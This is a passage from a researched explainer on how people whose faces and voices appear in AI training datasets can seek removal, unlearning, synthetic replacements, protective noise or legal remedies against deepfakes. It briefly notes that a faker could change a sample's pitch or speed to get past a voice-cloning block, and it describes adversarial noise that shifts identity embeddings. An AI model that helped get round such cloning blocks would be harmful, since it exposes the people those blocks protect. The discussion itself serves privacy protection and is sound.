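It is up to the uploader to delete a video, though. The vlogger can do so today, but the nurse has to persuade the health channel to take down an interview that may be one of its most popular. Deletion also doesn't remove copies people have already downloaded, and everyone who has used the list to train a model has had to download the footage.

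Those copies can then become datasets of their own. LRS3, the collection of TED talks, supplies video as well as links. In *The VVAD-LRS3 Dataset for Visual Voice Activity Detection*, Lubitz, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) cut its talks into 44,489 clips of about a second and a half, to teach robots to see whether a person is speaking. They planned to publish these as face pictures of up to 200 by 200 pixels, and they note that small children are among the speakers. If TED took down a talk, the speaker's face would remain in the new dataset.

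The need to reproduce results also pushes researchers towards storing video. If two teams use the same list a year apart, they will train on different footage because some of the videos will have disappeared, and neither can exactly reproduce the other's results. The person who shared the VoxCeleb torrent had the same worry.

### Asking to be taken out

Some dataset makers promise to remove people on request. To ask, the nurse would first have to learn that the dataset exists and find themselves in it. If it lists no names or addresses, the nurse would also have to give the makers a photo to compare with every face they hold.

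Suppose the nurse manages all this and the team deletes the clips from its next release. Other people have the earlier release, and each of them has to act too. If k people or organisations hold copies and each deletes theirs with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that no copy survives is:

P = qᵏ

If ten holders each independently have a 90 percent chance of complying with a removal request, the chance that all ten comply is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. With fifty holders, it is about 0.5 percent. These numbers are invented, and 90 percent is optimistic because many holders would never hear of the request.

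Partial removal can still be worthwhile. Taking the nurse out of the public release removes a scammer's easiest route to the clips, because scammers cannot browse copies on a company's internal servers. It also keeps the nurse out of collections that others build from later releases, and out of research deepfakes made from them. It does not affect models that developers have already trained.

### Replacing the people with synthetic ones

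A dataset of people who do not exist would make most removal requests unnecessary. Two projects have made progress toward one, but both started from real people.

In *SynVox2*, Miao, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to make a replacement for VoxCeleb2 after the original disappeared from Oxford's website. Their program splits each recording into the words, the pitch and a speaker embedding of 192 numbers. A small network rotates the embedding to turn it into an invented speaker's, and another network recombines the parts into sound. The researchers trained the rotation so that the invented voices would differ from the real ones and from each other.

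They tested whether a speaker-verification program could still link a converted recording to an original by the same person. They measured this with the *equal error rate*, the error rate when the program wrongly rejects matching pairs as often as it wrongly accepts mismatched ones. A rate of 50 percent would mean the program did no better than chance. The rate was 2 percent when both recordings were originals and between 28 and 35 percent when one was converted, so the voices were much harder to link but not anonymous. The versions that kept the original background sound were the easiest to link.

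The converted recordings were also worse for research. A speaker-recognition system trained on the real VoxCeleb2 had an equal error rate of 1.33 percent, while systems trained on the six synthetic versions had rates of 7.4 to 11.4 percent. Miao and colleagues attribute this partly to the invented voices being too similar. They add that privacy law may one day leave researchers no alternative.

Because the conversion keeps the words, anyone who transcribes a clip might find the original interview by searching for a sentence from it. The design also requires a trusted party to keep the real recordings, and the rotating network was trained on those recordings. A SynVox2 sample would be a poor starting point for cloning a celebrity's voice. But the collection contains no faces, so it cannot replace VoxCeleb2 for developers of talking avatars.

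Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026), in *SynthFaces*, went further with still pictures. They trained a model on about 50,000 identity embeddings of real faces from three existing datasets, then used it to produce embeddings for people who were in none of them. Image generators turned each of these embeddings into pictures. After filtering, the collection had 150,000 captioned images of about 15,000 invented people.

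To check that the model had not simply reproduced its examples, the team compared each invented face with the most similar real face in the training data. They measured distance as one minus the cosine similarity of the two faces' embeddings. The average distance was 0.74, compared with 0.43 for faces made by blending real people's embeddings. However, a few invented faces could still be close matches despite the high average. The check also covers only the 50,000 faces that the team used, so an invented face could resemble someone else.

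The invented faces ease the conflict between fairness and privacy. Karpukhin and colleagues measured how far each dataset's mix of ages, races and genders was from an even split, where 0 is perfectly even. SynthFaces scored 0.05, and the real datasets scored between 0.45 and 0.58. Developers can therefore add faces from neglected groups without filming more people.

Yet the pictures still look realistic because the image generators learned from photographs of real people. The team also used SynthFaces to improve a system that makes new pictures of a given person. Users can copy real people with such a system, even though the people in the dataset are imaginary.

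### Making a trained model forget

*Machine unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. It could remove a memorised person from the model. The surest method is to delete the data and retrain the model from scratch, which is very expensive for a large model.

Even perfect unlearning, which leaves a model as if it had never been trained on a person's recordings, does little to stop zero-shot cloning of their voice. After Kim and colleagues retrained VoiceBox without ten of its speakers, it still copied their voices almost as well as before.

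Kim and colleagues therefore set a different goal, which was a model that refuses to copy certain voices and works normally on the rest. Their method, *teacher-guided unlearning*, uses the fact that VoiceBox speaks in an arbitrary voice when it gets a text without a voice sample. For each speaker to be blocked, they give the model under training a text and a sample of that person's voice. The original model gets the same text but no sample. Training then pushes the first model's output towards whatever the second one produced. For all other speakers, training continues as usual. The computer minimises a weighted sum of two errors:

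L = 0.2 · L(other speakers) + 0.8 · L(blocked speakers)

Here L(other speakers) measures how badly the model reproduces the voices it should still copy, and L(blocked speakers) measures how far its output for blocked speakers is from the arbitrary voices. The arbitrary voice differs each time, so a user can't recover the person's voice by reversing a fixed change, such as the same rise in pitch for every blocked voice.

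The table compares this method with retraining and with an older unlearning method that pushes the model away from its original output for the blocked voices.

| Version of VoiceBox | Similarity, blocked speakers | Similarity, other speakers | Words wrong, blocked speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1% |
| Retrained without the ten speakers | 0.687 | 0.643 | 2.2% |
| Pushed away from its original output | 0.179 | 0.408 | 47.2% |
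| Teacher-guided unlearning | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4% |

A score of 0.169 is about what two different people get, so the clones no longer resembled the blocked speakers. The older method scored almost as low, but only because it made the model produce something close to noise for those samples, and it also made the model much worse at copying everyone else. With teacher-guided unlearning, human listeners' similarity ratings fell from 4.44 to 1.28 for the blocked speakers and stayed high for other speakers.

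Kim and colleagues also ran a smaller test, whose result matters most to the nurse. They blocked someone who had never been in the training data, and the similarity fell from 0.678 to 0.186. This kind of block can therefore protect people whom no dataset maker ever filmed, which deleting footage cannot do.

To be blocked, people would have to give the company recordings of their voices, and the main experiment used about 15 minutes from each person. Kim and colleagues also warn that blocking one person could stop the model from working for others who sound similar. They blocked at most ten speakers at a time in these tests, while a service with millions of users might face thousands of requests. The scores also come from unaltered recordings, and a faker could try changing the pitch or speed of a sample until it got past the block.

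TruS, a system by Lee and colleagues, avoids retraining by leaving the model's stored parameters unchanged and intervening while the model runs. When a user requests the voice of someone who has opted out, TruS shifts the internal values that represent the speaker's identity away from that person's. It is designed to keep the rhythm and emotion of the speech. Adding people to the opt-out list should therefore take much less computation.

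Both approaches depend on the company that runs the model. A service that handles every request on its own servers can apply a block to all its users. If the developers have published the model for download, users can keep a copy from before the unlearning or run the model without TruS. The nurse would also have to make the same request to every cloning service, including those used mostly by fraudsters.

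### Adding protective noise

People can also try to spoil their own footage for copying before they publish it. *Protective noise* is a pattern of tiny changes to a picture or recording that people barely notice but that misleads the programs that process it. Somebody who wants to protect a photo x runs software that looks for a change δ that solves:

make |E(x + δ) − E(x)| as large as possible, while no part of δ exceeds ε

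- E is a network that computes an identity embedding.
- δ is the change to each pixel, or to each point in a sound recording.
- ε is the largest change allowed, small enough that the picture or sound seems the same.

For example, if each pixel has a brightness between 0 and 255, ε might be 8. The software changes the picture slightly, measures how far the embedding has moved, and repeats this many times, each time in the direction that moves it furthest. A viewer still sees the nurse, but the embedding now matches somebody else, so a cloning system that relies on it generates a stranger's face. The same method works on voices.

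Protective noise has generally worked poorly, because compression or cleaning software often weakens it and noise designed against one system may fail against another. It also has to be added before anyone copies the file. A vlogger could add it to next week's video, but the nurse's interview is already online without it, and only the health channel could replace the file.

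## What legal rights and remedies do the people shown have?

Deleting clips, blocking a voice and replacing a file all require a dataset maker, a company or an uploader to cooperate, and the law can sometimes force them to. The nurse's rights depend on the country and on whether someone has only copied the interview into a dataset, has generated a fake from it, or has published that fake. The law helps most when someone has published a fake, especially a sexual one, and least when engineers train a system on a public video.

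### When a dataset maker collects the footage

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies in the EU and, in a separate version, in the UK, protects information about identifiable people even if it is already public. A dataset maker therefore needs a legal ground for copying the interview, such as consent or a *legitimate interest* (for example, research) that outweighs the interests of the people shown. The GDPR protects the nurse regardless of who owns the copyright in the video, so data protection law fits the nurse's complaint better than any other law at this stage.

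Under Article 14, an organisation that obtains someone's data from elsewhere must tell them, normally within a month. Oxford's privacy notice for VoxCeleb relies on the exemption in Article 14(5)(b), which applies if telling people would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, particularly in scientific research. An organisation using this exemption must protect people in other ways, such as by publishing the information it would have sent them.

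This exemption is harder to defend for VoxCeleb than for some other collections. Its makers had a list of names and could have contacted the celebrities through their agents. Writing to 1,251 people, or even 6,112, would have been tedious but possible. SpeakerVid-5M's makers had no names, but they could have messaged the uploaders, as the Prism team did. The exemption removes only the duty to inform people. The dataset maker still needs a legal ground for the copying, and people keep their other rights.

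One of those is the *right to erasure* in Article 17. A dataset maker must delete the nurse's clips if it no longer needs them, if it had no legal ground for copying them, or if the nurse objects and it has no strong enough reason to continue. It can refuse if deletion would make research impossible or seriously impair it. That would be a weak reason for keeping one person's clips out of 5.2 million, but a stronger one if thousands of people asked at once. A dataset maker that has published the clips must also take reasonable steps to pass the request on to others who hold them. It remains difficult in practice to trace copies or remove the clips' influence from a trained model.

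The nurse can complain to a regulator for free (in the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office) or sue for compensation. However, the GDPR covers organisations outside Europe only if they offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour, and a university team in China may do neither. Collecting a penalty from an organisation abroad is also hard. Several European regulators have struggled to collect fines of tens of millions of euros from Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-search engine from web photographs.

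The best-known American law on this subject, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, requires private companies to get written permission before they collect a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 if the violation was negligent and $5,000 if it was intentional or reckless. These sums add up across a large group, and Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case about its automatic tagging of faces in photos.

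Illinois's biometric privacy law may not help the people shown, even when dataset makers measure their faces or voices. Two Illinois residents sued Microsoft and Amazon under it for downloading an IBM dataset with facial measurements for a million Flickr photos, including theirs. In 2022 a federal judge in Seattle ruled for both companies because the relevant events had not happened mainly in Illinois. Two years later an appeals court held, in a case against Meta, that the law does not cover face measurements that cannot identify anyone. Makers of a dataset with arbitrary speaker IDs could use the same argument.

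China comes closest to requiring consent for training. Its 2023 rules require companies that offer generative AI to the public to have consent, or another legal basis, before they train on personal information. The rules do not cover research systems that the public cannot use.

In the United States, lawsuits over copied YouTube videos moved forward in 2026, but uploaders brought them. In August a federal judge in California let a case against Snap proceed, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026). The plaintiffs include Ted Entertainment, which runs the h3h3 Productions channel, and Matt Fisher, who makes golf videos. MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026) reports that another judge let a case by Ted Entertainment against ByteDance proceed in early October. A third judge did the same in a suit against Apple on 9 October, according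 to MediaPost's *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026). Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says* reports a similar ruling in New York against Runway, which makes video generators.

At this stage a judge considers only whether the claims would be valid if the plaintiffs' account of the facts were true, so none of these rulings establishes that training on copied videos is illegal. The cases also rest on copyright law. The one against Runway invokes the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which among other things forbids getting around technical locks on copyrighted works. Fisher can sue because he made his videos, not because he appears in them. If the nurse's interview had been among the copied videos, only the health channel, not the nurse, could have joined the case.

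If uploaders win, companies might become warier of copying videos, which would benefit the nurse. Companies might also start buying licences from channels instead. The health channel could then sell the interview for training, and copyright law would not require it to ask the nurse.

### When somebody generates a copy

Most American states recognise some form of *right of publicity*, which lets people control the commercial use of their name, face or voice. It was made for cases like Michel Janse's pill advertisement. It usually does not cover a fake that isn't used to sell anything, such as one meant to humiliate a colleague. Private people can often sue too, but damages tend to depend on the market value of a person's likeness, and the nurse's is worth little. Britain has no such right. A celebrity there can sue over a false endorsement by showing that it trades on their reputation with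 the public, which few nurses could show.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects everyone's voice as well as their name and face. It also lets people sue a company that supplies software whose main purpose is to copy a particular person without permission. That would cover a tool sold for imitating one singer, but probably not a general cloning service, which has many lawful uses.

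The proposed NO FAKES Act, which senators reintroduced on 20 May 2026, would create a similar right for the whole United States. According to Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026), this version would give every person the exclusive right to authorise highly realistic computer-generated copies of their voice or appearance, and heirs could keep the right for up to 70 years after the person's death. An individual who broke the law could owe $5,000 per work, and an online service that failed to comply could owe up to $750,000.

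The *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)* would require licences to use a person's likeness to be in writing, describe the intended uses specifically, and last no more than ten years while the person is alive, according to the Free Speech Coalition, the trade association of the American adult entertainment industry. This would make it harder for the health channel to buy permanent rights to the nurse's likeness with one vague sentence in a release form.

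The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the bill on 18 June 2026 but replaced its text (LegiScan, *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, 2026), so details of the May version may have changed. On 24 June, the bill joined the calendar of measures that the full Senate can take up, the latest step the Free Speech Coalition lists. The House committee had not yet considered its own version when the Senate committee voted, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy. ArcaMax reports that Marsha Blackburn, one of the two lead Senate sponsors, was negotiating with the White House to include the bill in a larger package of AI laws. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, says the bill would override future state laws on digital copies of people but leave in place those that existed on 2 January 2025, including the ELVIS Act.

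The bill covers copies of people, so it would give the nurse no claim against a company that only trained on the interview. The May version also shields accredited nonprofit educational institutions acting without any commercial purpose, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. That would probably protect university teams that make deepfakes of celebrities to train detectors.

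Chinese law applies to the service as well as the user. Since January 2023, services that let people edit faces or voices have had to remind users to inform the person being edited and get their separate consent. This reminder is a weak safeguard, no better than a box that users can tick without getting consent. China's Civil Code also forbids forging a person's likeness by technical means and gives voices similar protection. In 2024 the Beijing Internet Court awarded 250,000 yuan to a voice actor after companies used the actor's recordings to make an artificial voice.

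Denmark's bill would ban sharing a realistic deepfake without the consent of the person it copies, but not making one. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced it on 8 October 2026 and hopes it will take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). An earlier version was to start on 1 July 2026. The English text of that version, *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, protects everyone's physical characteristics, such as appearance and voice, until 50 years after their death, including those of foreigners.

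Danish criminal law already punishes some deepfakes. According to the draft bill's commentary, someone who publishes material that improperly manipulates another person's appearance can face a fine or up to six months in prison, and the same penalty applies to making sexual material of this kind. Victims normally have to bring the prosecution themselves. The bill mainly aims to give people a clear legal basis for demanding removal. According to Stones Law, breaking the new general rule would not be a crime under the 2025 political agreement, but Danish and EU authorities could fine platforms that leave the material up. Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes* adds that a court could order the copies removed or destroyed, but the injured person would have to bring the case.

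The copyright professor Bernt Hugenholtz has criticised the use of copyright law. In an article cited in a parliamentary question (Folketinget, *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del*, 2025), he called the Danish and Dutch bills the right idea in the wrong legal framework. Copyright traditionally helps people share creative work through licences and payment, whereas the right in these bills is meant to stop people from sharing. The government's choice does have a practical advantage, because platforms already have procedures for removing material that infringes copyright.

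### When somebody publishes a fake

Since 19 May 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 has required American platforms to remove an intimate image, real or AI-made, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to find and delete identical copies. The Act makes publishing such images a crime, with up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty. Victims can report a platform that ignores their request, but the Act does not let them sue the platform. The Act covers only intimate images, so it does not apply to a fake supplement advertisement or a cloned voice on the telephone.

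In England and Wales, sharing an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent has been a crime since January 2024. Making or requesting one has been a crime since February 2026, even if nobody else sees it. The Online Safety Act requires platforms to deal with illegal material. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine them up to 10 percent of their worldwide revenue, but it does not rule on individual complaints.

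An EU directive from 2024 gives member states until June 2027 to make it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes that are likely to cause serious harm. Some countries have broader laws. In France it is an offence to publish AI-generated images or speech of a person without their consent, unless the material is obviously artificial or carries a label, according to *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (European Commission IP Helpdesk, 2026). Sexual deepfakes are a separate offence there.

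The EU's Digital Services Act gives people a way to report illegal content to platforms, but other EU and national laws determine what is illegal. Reporting therefore works well for sexual deepfakes in a country that has banned them, but badly for a deepfake of a nurse recommending a vitamin, because the moderator may have no clear rule to apply. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes the Danish draft law as an attempt to supply a legal basis for using these procedures against unauthorised imitations.

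Labels protect viewers more than the people shown. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, due to apply from 2 August 2026, requires developers to make their systems mark artificial pictures, video and sound in a form that other software can detect. People who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that the material is artificial. The disclosure duty does not cover personal, non-professional use, so it would not apply to a former partner, and a fraudster would ignore it. China also requires labels, and South Korea has announced plans to require them on AI-generated advertisements, according to the IP Helpdesk.

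| Law | Status | Who can act for the person shown |
|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR | in force | the person, through the regulator or a court |
| Illinois biometric law | in force since 2008 | the person, in court |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | in force since July 2024 | the person, in court |
| NO FAKES Act (US) | approved in committee on 18 June 2026, on the Senate calendar since 24 June | the person, if it becomes law |
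| Danish bill | before parliament since 8 October 2026 | the person, through a platform or a court |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (US) | removal duty in force since 19 May 2026 | the person requests removal, the Federal Trade Commission enforces |
| Intimate deepfake offences (England and Wales) | sharing since January 2024, making since February 2026 | police and prosecutors |
| EU directive on violence against women | national laws due by June 2027 | police and prosecutors |
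| AI Act, Article 50 (EU) | start date 2 August 2026 | national authorities |
| Chinese rules on synthetic faces and voices | in force since January 2023 | regulators, or the person in court under the Civil Code |

Platforms have built their own tools, partly to stay ahead of such laws. In October 2025 YouTube began offering *likeness detection* to creators in its partner programme, which pays them a share of advertising income. A creator submits an identity document and a short video of their face. The system looks for that face in new uploads and lists possible matches. The creator can ask YouTube to remove any that are AI-made, but YouTube considers factors such as parody and does not promise to remove the video. Meta uses face recognition to find scam advertisements that feature celebrities.

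With these tools, people do not have to search for fakes themselves. But the tools were first available to those with a channel or a famous face, and the nurse had neither. Anyone who enrols must also give a company a clean recording of their face. Each tool covers only one company's platforms, so a fake detected on YouTube may stay up on TikTok.

### Free speech and wrongful removal

A person who can have a video removed can also try to silence a critic. A platform receives a removal request before any court has seen the video, and the risks of getting it wrong are lopsided. Suppose that leaving up an unlawful video costs a platform F, that removing a lawful one costs it c, and that the video has a probability p of being unlawful. A platform that wants to lose as little money as possible will remove it if:

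p · F > (1 − p) · c, which is the same as p > c / (F + c)

Suppose a platform could owe the $750,000 maximum reported for the NO FAKES Act if it leaves up an unlawful video, and would lose $10 if it removes a lawful one. To minimize its expected losses, it should remove any video with more than about a 1 in 75,000 chance of being unlawful. If wrongful removal cost it $5,000, the threshold would rise to about 1 in 150. The $10 and $5,000 are invented, and a platform's reputation matters too, but the example shows why critics expect platforms to remove too much when leaving up an unlawful video costs them far more than removing a lawful one.

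The TAKE IT DOWN Act gives platforms two days to remove a reported intimate image and protects those that remove material in good faith, but it gives uploaders no way to object. Civil liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, warned that people could use it to remove lawful images, such as news photographs or consensual pornography. Supporters reply that an intimate image can spread too widely to be recalled within two days, and that wrongly removing one seldom deprives the public of much. Accepting some wrongful removals seems reasonable for sexual images, provided that platforms check whether the person making the request is in the picture.

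The same trade-off is much worse for copies of people in general, because these include satire, documentary re-enactment and political criticism. Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* reports that Senators Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised free-speech concerns about the NO FAKES Act in committee, and Alex Padilla raised concerns about the duties it puts on platforms. The senators voted for it anyway, and Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel* reports that they expected to resolve the free-speech concerns before a vote of the full Senate. The bill has exceptions for protected speech, and according to Manatt, the May version also lets uploaders contest a removal and penalises people who knowingly misrepresent the facts. But an uploader has to know about the procedure and be willing to risk a lawsuit, so a comedian with a small channel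 may not contest a removal.

The earlier draft of Denmark's deepfake bill allows caricature, parody and criticism of the powerful unless the imitation is misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports the same limit in the October bill. According to a question in Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del*, the think tank Justitia objected that Danish law does not clearly define "misinformation", which could leave satirists unsure of what they may publish. Stampe concedes that the line will be hard to draw and would leave it to the courts, B.T. reports.

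Somebody turned a photo from Stampe's own profile into a video in which she seemed to speak. She told B.T. that seeing her own body and face manipulated feels like a violation, even if the video says it is satire. Her bill would still allow many such videos. That seems right for a minister, but less so for the nurse, because hardly anyone needs to satirise her to criticise the powerful.

### A teacher whose lecture is in a dataset

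Suppose a college in Leeds posts a teacher's public lecture about sleep on YouTube. The lecture ends up in SpeakerVid-5M. A year later a TikTok advertisement shows the teacher recommending a sleeping pill. Around the same time, a student makes a sexual deepfake of the teacher and sends it to classmates on a messaging app. The teacher has these options:

| Against whom | What the teacher can ask for | What stands in the way |
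|---|---|---|
| The dataset's makers | deletion of the clips, and perhaps compensation for the copying | the teacher has to find the lecture first; the makers are in China and may be outside the reach of UK law |
| Companies that trained on the dataset | the same | companies rarely disclose their training data, and deletion may not change the finished model |
| The student | a police investigation, for both making and sharing | the student may be a child, and classmates keep their copies |
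| The pill's seller | damages for libel or an order to stop | the advertisement must have seriously harmed the teacher's reputation; the seller can blame an anonymous salesperson |
| TikTok | removal of the advertisement | no fixed deadline for a fake that is not sexual |
| The college | removal of the lecture, or a copyright complaint about the advertisement | the college decides, and the pill's seller may already have a copy |

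The teacher's strongest case is against the student, and it does not require proving that anybody believed the fake or where the footage came from. The company that runs the messaging app can help less, because if the app encrypts messages end to end, the company cannot see the video to delete it.

The dataset plays almost no part in either claim about the fakes. The teacher could not show that the student or the pill's seller found the lecture through SpeakerVid-5M, or that a company's training on the dataset made the fakes possible. The teacher can complain to a regulator that the dataset's makers copied the lecture, and the regulator might agree, but this would not get the advertisement taken down or win the teacher compensation for the harm it did.

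The quickest way to get the advertisement removed may be a copyright complaint from the college. If the fakers put new lip movements on the original recording, they copied a work that probably belongs to the college, and platforms have established procedures for such complaints. The teacher's complaint is more serious, but it depends on TikTok's rules about impersonation. David Taylor-Robinson, in a similar position, waited more than six weeks while TikTok left the videos up. A court could order TikTok to identify the account holder, but the application would cost thousands of pounds and might reveal only a false name.

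The teacher would have somewhat different options elsewhere. In Tennessee they could sue the seller over the unauthorised use of their face and voice without proving serious harm to their reputation, but they would still have to find the seller. In Illinois they could try using the biometric law against a company that had measured their face, but they would have to show that enough of this happened in Illinois. If Denmark passes its bill, a teacher there could report the advertisement to TikTok as illegal simply because it copies them without consent. TikTok would then risk a fine if it left the advertisement up, but the seller could post it again from a new account.
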